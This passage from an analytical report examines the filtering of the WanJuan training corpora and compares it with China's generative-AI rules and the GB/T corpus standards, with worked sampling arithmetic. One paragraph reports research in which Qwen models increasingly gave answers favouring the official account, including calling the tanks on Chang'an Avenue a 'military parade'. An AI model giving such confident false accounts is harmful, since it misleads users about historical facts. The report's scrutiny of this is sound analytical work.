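To compile the rules, Wu and colleagues filtered two English-language collections of moral rules, Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus, and kept 71,411 entries. They also used a language model to extract 190,678 rules from Chinese datasets, discussion sites, the party newspaper *People's Daily* and Xuexi Qiangguo. Forty annotators checked a sample of 36,000, with two people reading each rule and a third settling disagreements. The team then ran further automated checks and removed near-duplicates to produce the final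 set.

Unlike WanJuan, this corpus is a resource for testing models and adjusting their answers. Its users can read the rules and delete any they object to, whereas WanJuan's users can read only the documents that the team kept.

*Adversarial Alignment* (2026) describes a value alignment framework that starts from the pretraining stage and adds training data on subjects that are sensitive in China. One component writes difficult questions, another answers them according to stated principles, and a third reviews the answers.

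The Chinese Basic AI Corpus of December 2023 has an openly political purpose. According to The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens*, the government approved the data as consistent with its policies. The Decoder attributes the release to a committee of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, while Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus* places the committee under the China Cyberspace Security Association. Conghui He and colleagues do not claim government approval in the WanJuan 1.0 paper.

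### Local values and contested facts

Wu and colleagues make a reasonable case for culturally specific values. They note that developers often test models against rules that mostly reflect Western experience, and they found examples on suicide, abortion and firearms that conflict with Chinese norms. A Chinese developer who adopts those rules is still choosing a set of values, mostly Western ones. In a test on six sensitive themes, including surrogacy and suicide, five Chinese annotators agreed with the corpus 87.5% of the time.

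However, five people cannot represent a country, and the framework comes from the state. Wu and colleagues answer that education, policy and the media have made the core socialist values part of ordinary Chinese norms. That may be true of honesty or friendliness, but it is harder to assume for political questions, on which people in China cannot freely publish their disagreement.

The main objection concerns facts more than morals. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compares Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship. In one example headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. A human reader and a system trained on Wikipedia both labelled the headline positive, while a system trained on Baidu Baike labelled it negative. The paper concludes that an unbiased training set would not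 exclude certain ideas in advance.

A model can advise against surrogacy and still explain why other people support it, and users can argue with the advice. When an event is missing from its training data, however, the model cannot alert users to the gap. It may also confidently give a false account, and a fluent answer gives users little reason to look elsewhere. Yang and colleagues report an answer that described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade". Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, they found that outright refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6% while answers favouring the official account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%.

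Wu and colleagues use the app Xuexi Qiangguo as a source of Chinese values, while Waight and colleagues use it to identify state-coordinated text. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the party publishes both moral advice and political claims on the app. A developer who wants only the moral advice has to separate the two document by document, which classifiers for pornography and violence cannot do.

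## How does this filtering compare with China's rules on training data?

Chinese rules on training data cover political offences, discrimination, copyright and privacy, as well as the pornography, violence and abuse that the WanJuan teams describe removing. They also include numerical tests for a corpus. But the duties apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, not to a laboratory that only publishes a dataset.

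### The rules now in force

The basic regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in 2023. Under Article 4, services must uphold the core socialist values. They may not generate content that, for example, incites subversion or separatism, harms the national image, or promotes terrorism or pornography. This clause concerns what a model produces. Article 4 mentions the choice of training data only where it requires developers to take effective measures to prevent discrimination.

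Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

The measures contain no numerical test for a corpus. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, added one in a technical document, TC260-003, and two national standards followed.

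| Document | Issued | In force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | July 10, 2023 | August 15, 2023 | Public generative AI services |
| TC260-003 | February 29, 2024 | No separate date | Safety tests for those services |
| GB/T 45654 | April 25, 2025 | November 1, 2025 | Safety tests for those services |
| GB/T 45652 | April 25, 2025 | November 1, 2025 | Pretraining and fine-tuning data |

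GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), grew out of TC260-003 and is now the document to consult. As a GB/T, or recommended, standard, it is not binding by itself, but companies have reason to follow it because it supports the filing process through which providers register services that could influence public opinion. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced, given intense competition among Chinese developers.

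The new rules of 2026 mostly concern particular uses and procedures. Order No. 21, in force since July 15, covers services that imitate a human personality in continuing emotional interaction. The Interim Measures have a broader scope, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations on Human-Like AI* reports that an earlier draft of the order would have directly regulated the values in training data by requiring these services' datasets to align with core socialist values, but the final order may differ.

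*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten government departments also issued measures on ethics review in April. A draft standard on grading the risks of AI applications followed in July, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes increased enforcement during the year to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. The 2025 standards remain the main reference for testing a pretraining corpus.

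### How a company tests a corpus

Before collecting any data, the company takes a random sample from each proposed source and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information". After collection, it samples each source again and discards any that exceeds the same limit. Under GB/T 45654, a source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset.

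The standards set no minimum sample size for this test, so a site that should fail can pass by luck. If 8% of a site's pages are unacceptable and the company samples 100 pages, there is nearly a one in five chance that it will find five or fewer bad pages and accept the site.

WanJuan-CC's blocklist of 13 million domains is the closest equivalent in the WanJuan papers, since it also excludes whole sites. However, the team does not report using a site's share of harmful pages to decide whether to exclude it.

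Next, the company filters all the data it has kept, using methods such as keyword lists, classifiers and manual spot checks. GB/T 45654 lists eight risks under the core socialist values and nine kinds of discrimination. The keyword list should contain at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums account for 2,500 entries, so the company has wide discretion over the rest. It should update the list at least once a week.

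WanJuan-CC's unpublished list of 36,289 words is more than three times the minimum length, but it may not cover the required subjects. Because the dataset is a fixed release, a company would also have to filter it again with an updated list.

GB/T 45652 requires providers to build separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language. WanJuan 1.0 had separate Chinese and English classifiers, which fits the classifier requirement. The standard also requires a record of what the filters did. The WanJuan 1.0 team may have kept one, but it published no removal rates.

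Finally, the company tests the filtered data in two ways:

- People read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.
- Software checks at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be acceptable.

In TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), both samples come from the corpus as a whole. GB/T 45654 requires separate samples for each type of data, such as text, images and video. The sampling methods in GB/T 45654 are in an appendix marked as reference material, but GB/T 45652 has the same pass rates in its main text.

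### What the pass rates mean for WanJuan

If people check 4,000 documents and 96% must pass, at most 160 may fail:

4,000 × (1 − 0.96) = 160.

This sample is large enough to give a fairly precise result. For a corpus with a true failure rate p and a sample of n documents, the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000) ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points. A corpus with 3% unacceptable documents would produce about 120 failures and almost always pass. One with 5% would produce about 200 and almost always fail, although each of its sources could have satisfied the earlier 5% test. Companies therefore can't rely on choosing acceptable sources and must filter them as well.

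WanJuan 1.0 has 220 million Chinese web documents. Software would have to check at least 22 million of them, and at most 440,000 could fail:

220,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 440,000.

In practice a company would apply the rule to all its text. WanJuan 1.0's text portion has 624 million documents, so the sample would be 62.4 million, and at most about 1.25 million of those could fail. The manual sample would still be only 4,000. Even a corpus that passes may contain a lot of unacceptable text, since 4% of the Chinese web documents is 8.8 million.

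The automated test looks stricter, but its result depends heavily on the software. The classifier for the later WanJuanSiLu dataset wrongly flagged 6.1% of harmless samples. At that error rate, an entirely harmless corpus would score 93.9% and fail, unless people reviewed the flagged documents. But a company that filters its data with a classifier and then tests the result with the same classifier will pass automatically, because it has already removed everything the classifier would flag. The standards do not require a different tool for the test, so the manual sample is better evidence.

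The WanJuan papers report neither pass rate. Zhang and colleagues found that 0.75% of the tokens in WanJuan were polluted, which is far below any of these limits and suggests the dataset would do well on pornography and gambling. But they counted tokens instead of documents, and their audit provides no evidence on most of the other risks.

### Comparing the categories

GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks, of which 29 count as illegal and unhealthy information. The other two concern inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical advice. The table groups these 29 risks and compares them with the filters that Conghui He and colleagues describe for WanJuan 1.0 and with those in the WanJuan-CC paper.

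| Risks in the standard | WanJuan 1.0 | WanJuan-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Subversion, separatism, harm to national security or image | Not named | Not named |
| Terrorism and extremism | Not named; violence filter may catch some | Not named; threat label may catch some |
| Ethnic hatred | Attack filter may catch some | Identity-hate label |
| Violence and pornography | Classifiers for both | Pornography classifier; threat label |
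| False and harmful information | Not named | Not named |
| Nine kinds of discrimination | "Bias" named, but no filter described | Identity-hate label covers part |
| Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | Not named | Not named |
| Privacy and personal information | No masking described | Masks standard formats |
| Harm to health, reputation, honour or use of a person's likeness | Attack filter may catch some | Insult and threat labels may catch some |
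| Other content that laws prohibit | Gambling | Not named |

The largest gap is in politics and the state, which the standard's first three risks under the core socialist values cover. A provider that trained on either dataset could not cite that dataset's paper as evidence that the team had removed text inciting subversion or separatism.

The standard also places violence and pornography under the heading of core socialist values. A team that removes pornography therefore does part of what that heading requires, even if it has no political filter. WanJuan 1.0's definition of value alignment, which covers pornography, violence and bias, overlaps with this heading and the one on discrimination.

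However, the standards use "value alignment" differently. GB/T 45652 recommends a value-alignment check (价值对齐检查机制) only for fine-tuning data, such as prompts and annotated examples. The check should find material that conflicts with "human values or ethics" (人类价值观或伦理道德), and the clause does not mention core socialist values. For pretraining data, the standard requires providers to remove illegal and unhealthy information, which it defines using the risk list in GB/T 45654.

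The rules do not require companies to remove all political text. Several of the listed offences involve inciting or promoting something, so a neutral history of a separatist movement would not necessarily count. "Harming the national image" is much vaguer, and a cautious company might apply it to ordinary criticism. But GB/T 45654 also requires testing a model on questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. A model trained on no political text could still respond, but probably not well.

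TC260-003 had one stricter rule on sources, which barred providers from using information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. WanJuan 1.0 includes Wikipedia articles, and China has blocked Wikipedia in all languages since 2019. On a strict reading, a provider would have had to leave those articles out, although the clause refers to blocked information rather than blocked sites. Neither of the 2025 standards contains this clause.

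### Who has to comply

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt research institutions and companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public, as the official questions and answers confirm. The standards likewise place their duties on service providers, who offer generative AI through a user interface or programming interface.

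Publishing a dataset is not such a service, so releasing WanJuan does not by itself require the laboratory to meet the 5%, 96% or 98% tests. The laboratory would have to comply as a provider if it offered the public in China a chatbot trained on the same text. Other laws, including those on copyright and personal information, can still apply to the dataset.

A company that trains a public chatbot on WanJuan 1.0 must itself follow the dataset's licence, sample the dataset as a source, filter the text and include it in the final tests. It also needs a legal basis for any personal information that remains. WanJuan-CC's masking reduces that problem but does not count as consent.

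The company must also use other sources, because GB/T 45652 requires several sources for each type of data and each language of text. Each source must supply at least 1% of the data of its type. If every web domain counted as a separate source, a company could use at most 100 domains per type, so assessors presumably treat a large crawl or dataset as one source.

A provider must record the names of an external dataset and its supplier, and keep any source information that comes with each document. Conghui He and colleagues deleted the names of media sources and publishers from the text when they cleaned the news articles in WanJuan 1.0's image-text portion. Unless separate metadata preserves these names, a company that finds a false or unlawful article may be unable to identify the outlet and check its other articles.

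WanJuan 1.0 supplies web links to its images instead of the files. GB/T 45654 treats material that a company downloads through such links as data it has collected itself. The company therefore also needs its own collection records for the images and must respect sites that forbid automated copying.

### Did the laboratory design WanJuan to meet these rules?

Neither Conghui He nor the laboratory is known to have said that the team designed WanJuan's filters to meet these rules, and the WanJuan 1.0 paper mentions no regulation. The match between the filters and the rules is therefore not evidence of the team's motive.

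TC260 lists Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory among the organisations that drafted TC260-003, so the laboratory knew the corpus tests directly by early 2024. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center helped to draft GB/T 45654, but the standard does not explain the center's relationship to the laboratory. Conghui He is not among the individual drafters of TC260-003 or either national standard, and the laboratory's role does not show that he helped to set the tests or applied them to WanJuan.

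The timing is weak evidence that the rules influenced the filtering. According to SourcePulse's dates, WanJuan 1.0 appeared on August 14, 2023, the day before the Interim Measures took effect. The dataset's "security upgrade" came that October, the same month as a preliminary draft of TC260-003. The laboratory may have wanted to make the data more useful to companies that had to comply. But developers outside China also remove pornography and abuse, so the team could well have built these filters without the rules.

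The role of the Large Model Corpus Data Alliance (大模型语料数据联盟) is also unclear. The laboratory and partner organisations formed it in July 2023 to supply training data, and the laboratory released WanJuan 1.0 jointly with alliance members. The paper does not mention the alliance, and it does not explain how the laboratory obtained the video from China Media Group and Shanghai Media Group or whether any outside organisation helped choose or check the text.
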